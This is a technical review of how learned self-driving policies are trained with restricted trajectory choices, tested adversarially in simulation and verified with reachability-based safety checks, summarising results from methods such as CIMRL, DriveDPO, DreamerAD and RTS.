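# Safe exploration and verification of learned black-box driving policies

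## What a learned driving policy is and what testing it involves

A driving policy is the function in a self-driving car that maps what the car senses to a planned motion or a control command. In the traditional design, one module finds a route, the next chooses a manoeuvre such as following or changing lane, and a third computes the exact motion. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes this design as a pipeline. A learned driving policy replaces some or all of the pipeline with a neural network, whose adjustable numbers (its weights) are set by training. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the car will brake for a child who steps out from behind a parked van. Researchers therefore limit what the network may try while it learns, and they test the finished network by searching for rare failures, estimating how often failures occur, or proving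 that some failures cannot happen.

In end-to-end driving, a single network takes in camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's own speed, and outputs a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions, headings and speeds over the next few seconds. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest notation, in which a trajectory is a list of points (x, y) at equal time intervals, measured from the car's current position. A separate and much simpler program, the controller, turns the plan into steering and pedal commands. In the loop described in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), the policy plans, the controller works out the commands that would follow the plan, and the car carries out the first of them. The policy then plans again from new camera images, so most of each plan is never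 driven.

### Learning from examples and learning by trial

Developers usually start with imitation learning. They collect observations, each paired with the trajectory that a human or other expert then drove, and train the network to minimise the average difference between its output and the expert's. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main weakness of this method. A small error moves the car slightly off the lane centre, into a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Experts seldom drift, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back.

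Closeness to a human trajectory is also a poor measure of safety. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. Stopping two metres short of where the human stopped is probably harmless, while stopping two metres beyond may mean hitting the car ahead, yet the usual squared-error measure penalises both equally.

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard terms. At each time step an agent, here the driving system being trained, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. In driving, the state often contains each vehicle's position, velocity and heading, and the action is often an acceleration and a steering angle (*A Comprehensive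 Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). An episode is one run, from the start until some event ends it. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

In *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, an agent in the driving simulator CARLA receives a reward of 1 − |v − v*|/6 at each step, where v is its speed and v* the speed appropriate to the traffic, both in metres per second. It loses 0.5 points for each metre it strays from the centre line of its route, 1 point for each radian its heading is off, and 0.1 points for an abrupt change of steering. A collision or traffic offence ends the episode with a penalty of 1 + v. Straying more than 3.5 metres from the route, or standing almost still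 for over 90 seconds, ends it with a penalty of 1.

A car driving at 5 m/s where 6 m/s is right, 0.4 metres off the line and otherwise steady, earns a reward of about 0.63 per step. The penalty for crashing at that speed is 6, roughly what the car earns in one second at the simulator's ten steps per second. The agent loses more from the crash ending the episode, because with the discount factor of 0.99 that Lim and colleagues use, the rewards from an endless run of such steps add up to about 63. The agent therefore avoids crashes mainly because they stop it from collecting reward, and in the plain version of the method it learns this by crashing.

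Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known in order to learn from them, and in driving some of those actions lead to crashes. A crash in a simulator wastes computing time, while a crash on a road can injure people. Even in a simulator, an agent that crashes early in most episodes learns little about the rest of the route. Developers now often train the agent by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning, so that it can already drive passably when its trials begin.

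### Why the finished network is a black box

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The second condition is the one that matters for driving. A company may have every weight of its own network and still have to test it through its inputs and outputs, because the methods that prove properties of small networks from their weights do not generally scale to networks with millions or billions of weights. White-box methods work from a full description of the system, and some systems fall between black box and white box.

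Opacity also makes a learned policy harder to repair than hand-written rules, where an engineer can find the rule that failed. Hu and colleagues note that developers of real vehicles have often used the learned part only for higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and kept conventional planning underneath as a safety layer. This layer checks the policy's choices for safety before they reach the car and replaces any that fail the check.

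### Exploring with pedals and exploring with plans

An agent can explore with raw commands, each made up of a steering angle and a pedal position, by varying those values at random around the network's current output. Lim and colleagues report that most reinforcement-learning drivers built for simulators have worked this way, partly because a car that follows a plan imperfectly accumulates tracking errors, which are most harmful on sharp bends. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise credits direct commands with needing no conversion from trajectory to control and with suiting quick reactions.

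A lane change shows the drawback. At ten actions a second, a four-second lane change takes forty steering commands in a row, first towards the new lane and then back to straighten the car. Independent random variations hardly ever produce such a sequence, and mostly make the car weave. A single steering angle also gives an engineer or a checking program very little idea of where the car is heading.

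If each action is a whole trajectory, the agent can try "one lane to the left" as a unit, and a program can compare the plan with the positions of other cars before the car carries it out. The agent can choose only from a set of trajectories, called the trajectory family, so developers can restrict exploration in advance by limiting that set.

Restricting the policy to a family of well-formed trajectories rules out clumsy plans but still allows dangerous ones, such as a smooth lane change into an occupied lane. It also doesn't limit the path the car actually drives, because the car carries out only the beginning of each plan. An agent that alternates between choosing left and right can weave even if every planned trajectory is smooth.

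### Three kinds of trajectory family

Suppose a car is in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind a slow van, and the centre of the next lane is 3.5 metres to the car's left.

A family can have continuous parameters. In Lim and colleagues' design, the agent picks a forward acceleration between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s² and a sideways offset from the route of up to 3.5 metres either way, a range they chose to cover a full lane change. Each plan lasts one second. The forward acceleration stays constant, and the sideways position follows a fifth-degree polynomial, d(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t² + c₃t³ + c₄t⁴ + c₅t⁵. The sideways position, speed and acceleration at the start and end of the plan determine the polynomial's six coefficients. To pull out from behind the van, the agent picks an offset of 3.5 metres to the left.

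A feasibility check calculates how far the car could move sideways in that second, accelerating at 3 m/s². If the car has no sideways motion yet, the distance is ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 metres. The check cuts the first plan back to that distance, and later plans complete the change.

A trajectory vocabulary is a finite list of trajectories that a car can follow. Sun and colleagues describe the usual way to build one, which is to cluster a large set of recorded human trajectories and keep one representative of each cluster. In each scene, a network scores every entry and the car follows the one with the highest score. Shang and colleagues treat the list as the set of possible actions, and their policy gives each entry a probability. For the car behind the van, the list might hold a few dozen leftward curves of varying sharpness and speed. If reaching the gap in the next lane requires a curve between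 two entries, the agent has to choose one of the two. The resulting inaccuracy is called discretisation error.

Longer lists reduce the error but take more memory and computation to score, and the usual limit has been several thousand entries. Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by splitting a trajectory into a path (where the car goes) and a speed profile (how fast it moves along the path). Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 trajectories, and the network only has to score the promising combinations in full. A list is also useful for safety work because engineers can examine every entry before training starts, although an entry's safety still depends on the traffic around the car.

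The last kind uses a neural network, called a generator, to produce a new set of proposals for each scene instead of using a fixed list. A scoring step then chooses among them. Some generators predict the trajectories directly, while others, called diffusion models, start from random noise and refine it in steps. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses a generator to avoid discretisation error, and refines its proposals over several rounds. For the car behind the van, the proposals could be leftward curves fitted to the actual gap. The drawback is that the family now consists of whatever the generator can produce, which nobody can write down. There are also hybrids, such as *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025), which adds a generator's proposals to a fixed vocabulary and scores them all together.

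### The driver and the tester

Testing introduces a second agent that explores, in addition to the driver. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on safety validation describes a set-up in which the policy under test drives in a simulator while an adversary disturbs its surroundings to make it fail. The disturbances may be sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users or the weather. In Corso and colleagues' formal version, the adversary chooses a sequence of disturbances **x**, and the simulator, running the policy, turns **x** into a sequence of states f(**x**). The adversary succeeds if f(**x**) violates a safety property ψ, for instance that the car never touches another road user.

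The tester can itself learn by reinforcement, but it gains reward for a collision instead of losing it as the driver does. Because collisions are rare, the tester commonly gets partial reward for a near miss, based on the smallest distance between the cars.

Developers can confine the driver to a family, mainly to reduce unsafe behaviour while it learns. They can also confine the tester, so that the unsafe behaviour it finds is worth knowing about. An unconfined tester can make a neighbouring car swerve across from half a metre away, a test that no policy could pass. If the neighbouring car may only make lane changes of the sort human drivers make, a collision is much more likely to point to a fault in the policy. Corso and colleagues mention a looser version, a penalty on disturbances that break set constraints, which keeps hostile simulated drivers within traffic law. If the family is too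 narrow, the tester will miss the failures that fall outside it.

### Open loop and closed loop

All of this assumes that the policy's actions affect what happens next, but in many published tests they do not. In open-loop testing, the policy receives recorded sensor data, and an evaluator compares each plan with what the human driver did next. If the policy steers half a metre too far left, the next image still comes from the human's position in the middle of the lane. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the policy can recover from them, as Yang and colleagues point out, and imitation learning is weak in both respects.

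In closed-loop testing the policy's actions change what it meets next, and the half-metre error is still there at the following step. Some tests are only partly closed-loop. The first version of the NAVSIM benchmark lets the policy plan once, then simulates the plan for a few seconds in traffic that does not respond. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates new sensor images from wherever the tested car goes, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The recorded traffic is realistic up to a point, but a recorded driver will not brake for a car that was not there at the time. The usual alternative is to have software drive the other cars so that they react, but the result then depends partly on how realistically the software drives.

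### What a test can ask

Falsification is the search for at least one case in which the policy fails. One is enough, and an engineer can replay and study it. A search that finds no failure is much less conclusive, since it may not have covered the cases where the policy fails. A refinement is to search for the most likely failure, which requires a disturbance model, a probability distribution p(**x**) over everything that can vary in the test.

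Estimating a failure probability also requires a disturbance model p. The probability is P = E[1{f(**x**) violates ψ}], the average, over disturbances drawn from p, of a variable that is 1 when the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. P depends on both the policy and the disturbance model, so if simulated drivers cut in twice as often, P may well rise even if the policy is unchanged. For a good policy, P is also very small, so plain random runs rarely produce a failure. Testers therefore use importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur under p and weights the results to correct for it.

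Formal verification aims to rule out failure entirely by proving mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats it separately from methods that rely on sampling. Many verification proofs use a reachable set, which is all the states or positions a vehicle could occupy under stated assumptions, and show that it contains no collision. Successful test runs cannot prove this, however many there are, because a car can meet infinitely many situations. But the proof holds only for the model and its assumptions. If it assumes that no other car brakes harder than 8 m/s², it does not cover situations in which one does.

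## Training experiments with a limited choice of trajectories

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed why penalizing crashes heavily, the obvious way to teach an agent to avoid them, works badly once crashes are rare. The paper's argument is still a strong reason for taking some choices away from the learner, although later experiments are mixed on how much this restriction achieves by itself.

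### Why a crash penalty teaches so little

Suppose an episode ends in a crash with probability p, a crash gives a total reward of −r, and every other episode gives a total between −1 and 1. Crashes lower the expected reward by pr. If pr is much smaller than 1, the agent can gain more by overtaking boldly than it loses from the extra crashes. The penalty r therefore has to be much larger than 1/p.

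Ordinary penalties fall far short of that. Under Lim and colleagues' reward, the agent loses at most about 106 points for a crash at 5 m/s, 6 as a penalty and up to 100 in future reward, since no step earns more than 1 point. If it crashes once in a million episodes, the average loss is about 0.0001 points per episode, which it could make up by driving very slightly closer to the target speed.

A huge penalty causes a different problem. Training relies on averages over sampled episodes, and rare, enormous penalties make those averages very unstable. The variance of the total reward R is E[R²] − (E[R])². Crashes contribute pr² to E[R²], and E[R] cannot be further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

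Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

When p is small and r is at least 1/p, the right-hand side is close to pr².

If the crash probability is one in a million and the penalty is 10 million, the expected penalty is 10 points per episode, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward. The variance is about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸, so the standard deviation is about 10,000. An average over N episodes has a typical error of 10,000/√N, so an estimate good to within 1 point needs about 100 million episodes, of which about 100 end in a crash. As a fraction of the expected penalty, the error is about 1/√(Np), where p is the crash probability, and this doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. The developer therefore needs about 100 crashes to estimate the expected penalty to within 10%, even if the penalty is changed.

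The driving network in *CLEAR* (2026) learned from 100 million samples in parallel copies of the CARLA simulator, which took about six days. If a sample is one time step and an episode lasts 250 steps, the length that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume for a busy merge, then the 100 million episodes amount to 250 such training runs, or about four years of computing. This computing would produce one estimate for one fixed policy, but training changes the policy continually. The usual way to reduce noise in the estimates is to subtract a baseline, a prediction of the typical reward, from each episode's result. That fails here because the baseline has to be estimated from the same few crashes.

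The argument applies only to policies that are already good, since a policy early in training crashes often and has plenty to learn from. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that safety-critical events later become so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about these events, and that each improvement in safety makes them rarer.

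Liu and Feng also state the problem mathematically. Training changes a network's weights along a gradient, the direction that raises the objective fastest, and estimates this gradient by averaging over samples. They assume that ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, but that a single ordinary sample's contribution is typically as large as a critical one's. If critical samples make up a share P of the data, the estimate from all the data has at least 1/P times the variance of an estimate that counts only the critical samples. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The noise in this result comes from ordinary driving, whereas in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' lemma it comes from the crashes.

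The first assumption suits Liu and Feng's example, a network that learns to control hostile traffic in a test, but it suits a driver less well, because a driver learns to hold a lane from ordinary samples. Liu and Feng point out that the assumption mainly simplifies the mathematics, and that the variance still grows dramatically if the ordinary contribution is close to zero rather than exactly zero.

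They suggest training on more rare events (as in dense reinforcement learning, which they developed for testing), building networks that generalise better from few examples, and making dangerous situations less frequent, for instance by combining learning with rules based on a traffic model. Restricting trajectories is an attempt to do the last of these.

### Moving the safety rules outside the learner

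Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' own remedy splits the policy in two. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a sideways position (the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes), and a label of "give way", "go first" or "keep clear" for each nearby car. A conventional optimisation program then looks for the trajectory that best fits these desires. If the label is "give way", the program penalises a trajectory unless the car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle.

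The program also has hard constraints, which apply whatever the desires are. The plan must stay on the road and must not come close to another car's predicted position at nearly the same moment. If the agent unwisely chooses to go ahead of a lorry, the program returns the best plan that still satisfies the constraints. The reward can then cover comfort and progress without an enormous crash penalty.

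With seven sideways positions and eight cars nearby, there are still 7 × 3⁸ = 45,927 possible Desires, even without counting the choice of speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore arrange the choices in a graph. The agent first decides whether to change lane, then whether to go, push in or wait, and labels the other cars one at a time. Once the agent has decided on a lane change, it can learn the labels from stretches of two or three seconds instead of the full 25 seconds, which also reduces the variance.

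The constraints compare the plan with only one predicted path for each car, so a driver who does something else can cause a crash even if the plan satisfied every constraint when it was made. Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS), a later method that comes with a proof, checks plans with reachable sets instead.

### Early experiments with polynomial trajectories

*Safe Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Self Driving* (Coad, Qiao and Dolan, 2020) trains an agent to choose whole plans on a simulated road with stationary obstacles. The agent picks a sideways shift and a change of speed for each of the next three rows of a grid, and a smooth polynomial curve joins the points. A check then finds the nearest plan that avoids the obstacles and excessive cornering forces. The car follows the agent's plan if it is close enough to this safe plan, and otherwise follows the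 safe plan. The tolerance leaves a small loophole, since a plan can be close to a safe one without being safe itself.

Over 1,000 episodes, the agent's plans had less than half the jerk (abrupt change of acceleration) of plans from an exhaustive search of the grid, and the agent found each plan about nine times faster. These results are good evidence about comfort and computing time, but they provide little evidence about safety in traffic because nothing else on the road moved. The measurements also do not include an agent that works the pedals directly.

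Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker (2022) tried both kinds of action in *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learned offline from a fixed batch of about 500,000 samples of random behaviour in a traffic simulator. Once a second, it chose a target speed, a target sideways position, and how long to take to reach each. The rest of the trajectory was calculated with polynomials. In 80 test scenes on a three-lane motorway with 10 to 80 other cars, the agent caused no collisions, stayed on the road, and drove faster on average than four comparison agents.

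They then collected data with random throttle and steering commands, one every 0.2 seconds. The car broke its steering or acceleration limits so often that the batch contained hardly any useful driving, and an agent trained on it never learned to keep its runs from ending in failure. This is among the most direct evidence in the field that restricting trajectories helps, but the two setups differed in more than the choice of trajectories. The trajectory agent decided only once a second, and a formula kept its random target speeds within the car's acceleration limits during data collection.

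The agent still needed crashes in its training data. When Mirchevska and colleagues removed every failed run from the batch, the trained car collided after about five seconds. It did best when around 30% of the samples ended in failure, and larger shares made it slow and cautious. A random driver easily produces that many failures, so their rarity is hardly a problem in this experiment.

Lim and colleagues tested the same idea with an agent that learns as it drives. They took the architecture and most of the training scheme from Roach, an earlier agent that outputs pedal and steering commands, but had their agent choose polynomial trajectories instead of commands. On two CARLA benchmarks, its driving score was 5% and 11% higher than that of the best command-based agents, and its success rate was 8% and 19% higher. Here too the trajectories came with other improvements, including a coordinate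 system that follows the bends of the road, so the network doesn't have to learn every curve separately. The scheme inherited from Roach also makes more use of each crash by adding a training term that pushes the agent's choice of acceleration towards braking in the 100 steps before the collision.

### CIMRL: choosing among human-like proposals

In the polynomial experiments, an engineer chose the family of trajectories. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) took it from imitation learning instead. The self-driving company Nuro trained this method in simulation and then ran it on public roads.

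At each decision, a motion generator, typically a network pretrained on human driving, proposes a set of trajectories. Two other networks, called critics, rate each proposal a in the current situation s. The task critic estimates Q_task(s, a), the discounted sum of future rewards for things such as progress along the route. The risk critic estimates Q_risk(s, a), the discounted sum of future penalties for events such as collisions. The agent sets aside every proposal whose Q_risk exceeds a threshold ε. If any proposals remain, a task policy chooses among them. If none remain, a recovery policy chooses for low risk until a proposal meets the threshold again.

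For the car behind the slow van, the generator might propose staying in its lane, pulling out now, or pulling out after the next car has passed. If a fast car is approaching in the left lane, the risk critic should rate the risk of pulling out now above the threshold, which leaves the task policy the other two options.

Booher and colleagues added two refinements. A hard threshold can make the car switch abruptly between plans, so they divide the task value by a function that grows with risk, which lowers a plan's score gradually as it gets more dangerous. They also changed how information about a crash reaches earlier time steps. Many learning methods pass it back one step per update, although the mistake may have happened several seconds before the impact. CIMRL passes it back through all the steps at once, starting from the end of the recorded stretch.

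None of this guarantees safety. The risk critic is a neural network that learns from crashes, so the curse of rarity applies to it as well, and the recovery policy can only choose among the trajectories the generator produces.

The public test used Waymax, a simulator built on traffic recorded by Waymo's vehicles. The comparison included the motion generator driving alone, which is pure imitation, and a continuous-action version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method.

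| Driver | Collisions | Off road | Mean distance from the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, likeliest proposal | 41.29% | 14.22% | 29.93 m |
| Imitation, sampled proposal | 43.28% | 15.39% | 30.78 m |
| SAC, continuous actions | 18.03% | 24.73% | 0.58 m |
| CIMRL | 16.76% | 21.65% | 1.62 m |

CIMRL cut the collision rate by about 25 percentage points compared with the better imitation driver. SAC cut it by 23 points without any trajectory proposals. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from closed-loop reinforcement learning, and at most a small part from restricting the choice of trajectories. That small part may instead come from CIMRL's risk critic and recovery policy, which SAC lacks. The imitation driver's average distance of 30 metres from the recorded drive suggests that it was also a weak baseline.

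CIMRL also left the road 1.5 times as often as imitation did. Booher and colleagues attribute the high failure rates to the generator. Its goals turn with the car, so small heading errors add up until the goals lie off the road, and then no choice among the proposals can prevent the failure.

Nuro tested CIMRL in-house on 30,000 difficult scenes and reported results only relative to imitation, which was set at 100. CIMRL with imitation proposals scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. When the developers added plans from a hand-written planner, the "stuck" figure fell to 17, but collisions rose to 88. Booher and colleagues note that a larger set of actions makes exploration harder. Part of the explanation may also be that a car that gets stuck less often meets more traffic.

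Other road users in this test replayed their recorded movements without reacting, so Booher and colleagues did not expect any policy to avoid every collision. They label these results "real world" although the figures come from simulation, and give no collision rate for the road vehicles.

### DriveDPO: learning preferences over a vocabulary

A fixed vocabulary makes it possible to score every available plan in advance. In DriveDPO, Shang and colleagues used one with 8,192 entries, built in the usual way from recorded human driving. For every training scene, a simulator carries out each entry and gives it a score between 0 and 1:

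PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC measures whether a plan avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC whether it keeps a safe time to collision, and C its comfort. The rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, so a plan that scores zero on either gets zero overall.

The first training stage combines this score with similarity to the human driver. The network learns to give each entry aᵢ a probability proportional to

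Sim(aᵢ)^0.1 × PDMS(aᵢ),

where Sim falls exponentially with the distance between the entry and the human trajectory. The small exponent makes safety dominate. An entry at distance 1 with a score of 0.3 gets a weight of e^(−0.1) × 0.3 ≈ 0.27, while an entry at distance 4 with a score of 0.9 gets e^(−0.4) × 0.9 ≈ 0.60.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from the training of language models. The policy samples 1,024 entries. The winner, a_w, has the highest combined weight. The loser, a_l, is the entry closest to the human trajectory among those with a safety score below 0.3, which makes it a plan that looks human but is dangerous. Training then minimises

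L = −log σ( β [ log(π(a_w)/π_ref(a_w)) − log(π(a_l)/π_ref(a_l)) ] ).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the reference copy.

Scoring thousands of plans per scene considerably eases the rarity problem, although it does not make rare scenes more common. The simulator identifies bad plans in every scene, so training does not need a million episodes to include one.

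The main test is the first version of NAVSIM, a partly closed-loop benchmark with about 12,000 recorded scenes. The maximum score is 100, and human drivers score 94.8 overall. The following variants all choose from the same vocabulary of trajectories.

| Training signal | Overall (PDMS) | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
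| Simulator score only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Both, then DPO | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

The vocabulary stayed the same, so it cannot explain the 7.5-point gap between the top and bottom rows. The simulator score mostly helped the policy stay on the road, and human similarity prevented the aggressive driving that resulted from using the simulator score alone. The method for picking the loser also mattered. DPO reached only 89.3 when the loser was the lowest-weighted sample.

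The vocabulary may have contributed nothing to the score. Transfuser has the same perception design but outputs a trajectory directly and learns only from human driving. It scored 84.0, slightly more than the human-only variant with the vocabulary. The vocabulary does, however, provide a practical way to score and compare plans.

Another problem is that the benchmark scores the policy on the same measure it was trained on. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk. They also tested DriveDPO on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. It completed 30.62% of routes successfully and the best earlier method in their comparison completed 30.00%, a difference of about one route. They did not repeat the comparison of training signals there, so these results don't show whether the preference stage helps when the car's errors affect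 the situations it faces next.

### DreamerAD: restricting exploration to suit the simulator

DriveDPO needs a simulator that can score plans from recorded positions of everything on the road. In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead used a world model for training. This is a network that predicts what the car's camera would see next if the car followed a given trajectory. Their original model took 100 refinement steps and about two seconds per frame, which was too slow for reinforcement learning. They retrained it to predict in one step, which took 0.03 seconds, and left the predictions in compressed form.

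World models produce nonsensical predictions when a plan is unlike anything in their training data. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues start with 8,192 trajectories and keep only those whose end point is within 10 metres lengthwise, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees of heading of the human driver's. They then select 256 of these, spread evenly from side to side. This restriction mainly keeps the simulator accurate and protects safety only indirectly.

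A reward network, trained on scores from NAVSIM's simulator, rates each imagined drive at half-second intervals up to four seconds. At each interval the reward is

log( ∏ rᵢ^(wᵢ) × Σ wⱼ rⱼ ).

The product covers avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. The sum covers progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort, and the w's are weights. If any safety term approaches zero, the logarithm becomes very negative, and no amount of progress can make up for it.

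In each scene the policy proposes a trajectory, and the algorithm samples a group of trajectories from the vocabulary, including some close to the proposed one. Each sampled trajectory receives an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated within the group. If four trajectories have rewards of −0.2, −0.3, −0.3 and −4, their advantages are about 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −1.7. Training makes the trajectories with positive advantages more likely and the dangerous one less likely, with a cap on the size of each change. Additional terms keep the policy close to human driving and to its earlier version. After training, the policy outputs its own continuous trajectory, so the vocabulary limits only the trajectories it tries during training.

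On NAVSIM's second version, which adds further driving rules to the score, the total rose from 85.1 to 87.7. The collision avoidance score rose from 97.1 to 98.0 and the score for staying on the drivable area from 95.7 to 97.2, while progress fell by 0.8. Yang and colleagues also replaced the vocabulary with freer ways of exploring, keeping the rest of the method the same. Random changes to the points of a plan gave 86.6, and randomness inside the trajectory generator gave 87.0. These alternatives therefore achieved 1.5 and 1.9 points of the 2.6-point gain, and using the vocabulary instead added another 1.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Jagged plans, which the world model handled badly, seem to explain the difference. The tables give one figure per variant, with no spread across repeated training runs, so this difference could partly be luck.

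### What produced the gains

The benefit of restricting the choice of trajectories depends heavily on what the restriction replaces. Mirchevska and colleagues' agent learned to drive only with the restriction, where the alternative was random pedal commands. The gain was roughly a point over SAC in Waymax, and also over freer sampling around an already competent policy in DreamerAD.

Newer results suggest that the reward and closed-loop practice contribute more. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate candidate trajectories and a second network, the discriminator, to rank them. Reinforcement learning trains the discriminator in closed loop. *RAD-2* avoids applying reinforcement learning to the generator's full output because a reward is a single number and a trajectory has many, so it is hard to tell which part of a plan earned the reward. The generator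 learns from the driving results only how to adjust its plans along the direction of travel, for instance by slowing down. During training, the car also keeps to a chosen plan for a fixed time, so that the outcome reflects one decision instead of several.

The collision rate was 0.234, 56% lower than the 0.533 of a planner that also generates its trajectories by diffusion. Both planners draw on similar families of trajectories, so the training probably explains most of the improvement. The simulator also limits this result, because it shifts recorded scenes to match the car's new position, so the other traffic follows the recording whatever the car does. Gao and colleagues also drove the system in city traffic, where they report smoother driving and better perceived safety.

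*Apollo World* (2026) compares a traffic simulation model with a fixed motion vocabulary before and after reinforcement learning. Training lowered the model's collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60% but increased its average distance from recorded trajectories from 0.74 to 0.78 metres, so less human-like motion was safer in this case. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* reports a similar finding for one driving policy tested in closed loop. The policy's plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in collisions (a median of 1.2 metres) than in completed episodes (2.0 metres).

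A tighter restriction can also increase collisions. *DriveAnchor* (2026) ran a separate round of reward training with each list of trajectories. With a list of 100 trajectories, 0.54% of long-range candidate plans collided with stationary objects, compared with 0.28% with a list of 2,398. Shorter lists leave larger gaps between trajectories. These rates are for candidate plans before the final selection, and no car drove them.

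A policy can also have a low collision rate because it often gets stuck. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) compares AutoVLA, which builds its plan from a list of short motions, with a continuous planner in a closed-loop simulator. AutoVLA had at-fault collisions in 5% of runs and the continuous planner in 11.67%, but AutoVLA completed only a third of its routes, compared with 72% for the continuous planner, because its jagged plans often left it stuck. All the percentages are consistent with 60 runs per policy, which would mean three collisions against seven, too few to tell which policy is safer per kilometre driven.

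## Proofs that a policy stays safe while it explores

Training keeps changing a policy's weights, so a proof about one version would not cover the next. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives this as one reason to verify individual actions instead. At each decision, a program checks whether an action is safe in the current situation and blocks it if not. The proof is about this program, so it holds whatever the network chooses, even if the network's weights are still random.

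The hard constraints of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and CIMRL's learned risk critic also block choices, but neither guarantees safety. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a check and proves that it keeps a vehicle safe as it moves among stationary obstacles.

### How RTS checks a plan

Every trajectory in the RTS family ends with the vehicle at a standstill. Every two seconds, the simulated car's agent picks a speed between 0 and 5 m/s and a sideways position up to 1 metre to either side. Polynomials then define a trajectory in which the car reaches the chosen speed after two seconds, reaches the chosen position after four, and stops after six. Normally the car drives only the first two seconds before a new plan replaces the rest. If no new plan arrives, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre at the end of the trajectory and brakes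 to a stop.

Before training starts, a program computes the reachable set of the plans. It divides the six seconds into 120 intervals and finds, for each interval, a region containing every position that any plan in the family could lead to. It also records which choices lead to which positions, so that it can later extract the slice belonging to a single plan. Without slicing, it would have to treat the car as if it might follow any plan in the family, and it would reject far more plans.

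The regions are zonotopes, shapes of the form c + β₁g₁ + … + βₘgₘ, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each β can take any value from −1 to 1. In one dimension a zonotope is an interval, and in two it is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. Zonotopes make the arithmetic fast. Two of them overlap exactly when the centre of the first lies inside the zonotope formed by adding the first one's vectors to the second's, so the collision check only has to test whether a point lies inside a polygon.

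A car never follows its plan exactly, so the program also needs a set of possible tracking errors. Shao and colleagues simulate a detailed model of the car and its controller at the extreme combinations of starting state and plan. They then draw a box that covers both the deviations from the plan and the body of the car. Adding this box to the planned positions gives a region that should contain the whole car during each interval. A plan passes if this region doesn't overlap any obstacle in any of the 120 intervals, including those in which the car brakes.

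If the agent's plan fails, the program samples other choices of speed and sideways position, sorts them by distance from the agent's choice, and takes the first that passes. If none passes, the car continues with its previous plan and brakes to a stop.

### A braking example

Suppose that each plan holds a chosen speed v for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the car stops. An obstacle stands 30 metres ahead, and the car is never more than 1 metre from where the plan puts it. Ignoring the time the car needs to reach the chosen speed, the plan passes if

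0.5v + v²/(2 × 6) + 1 ≤ 30.

The highest safe speed is −3 + √357, or about 15.9 m/s (57 km/h). If the agent outputs 18 m/s, the plan needs 9 + 27 + 1 = 37 metres and the program rejects it. If the samples are 0.5 m/s apart, the replacement is 15.5 m/s.

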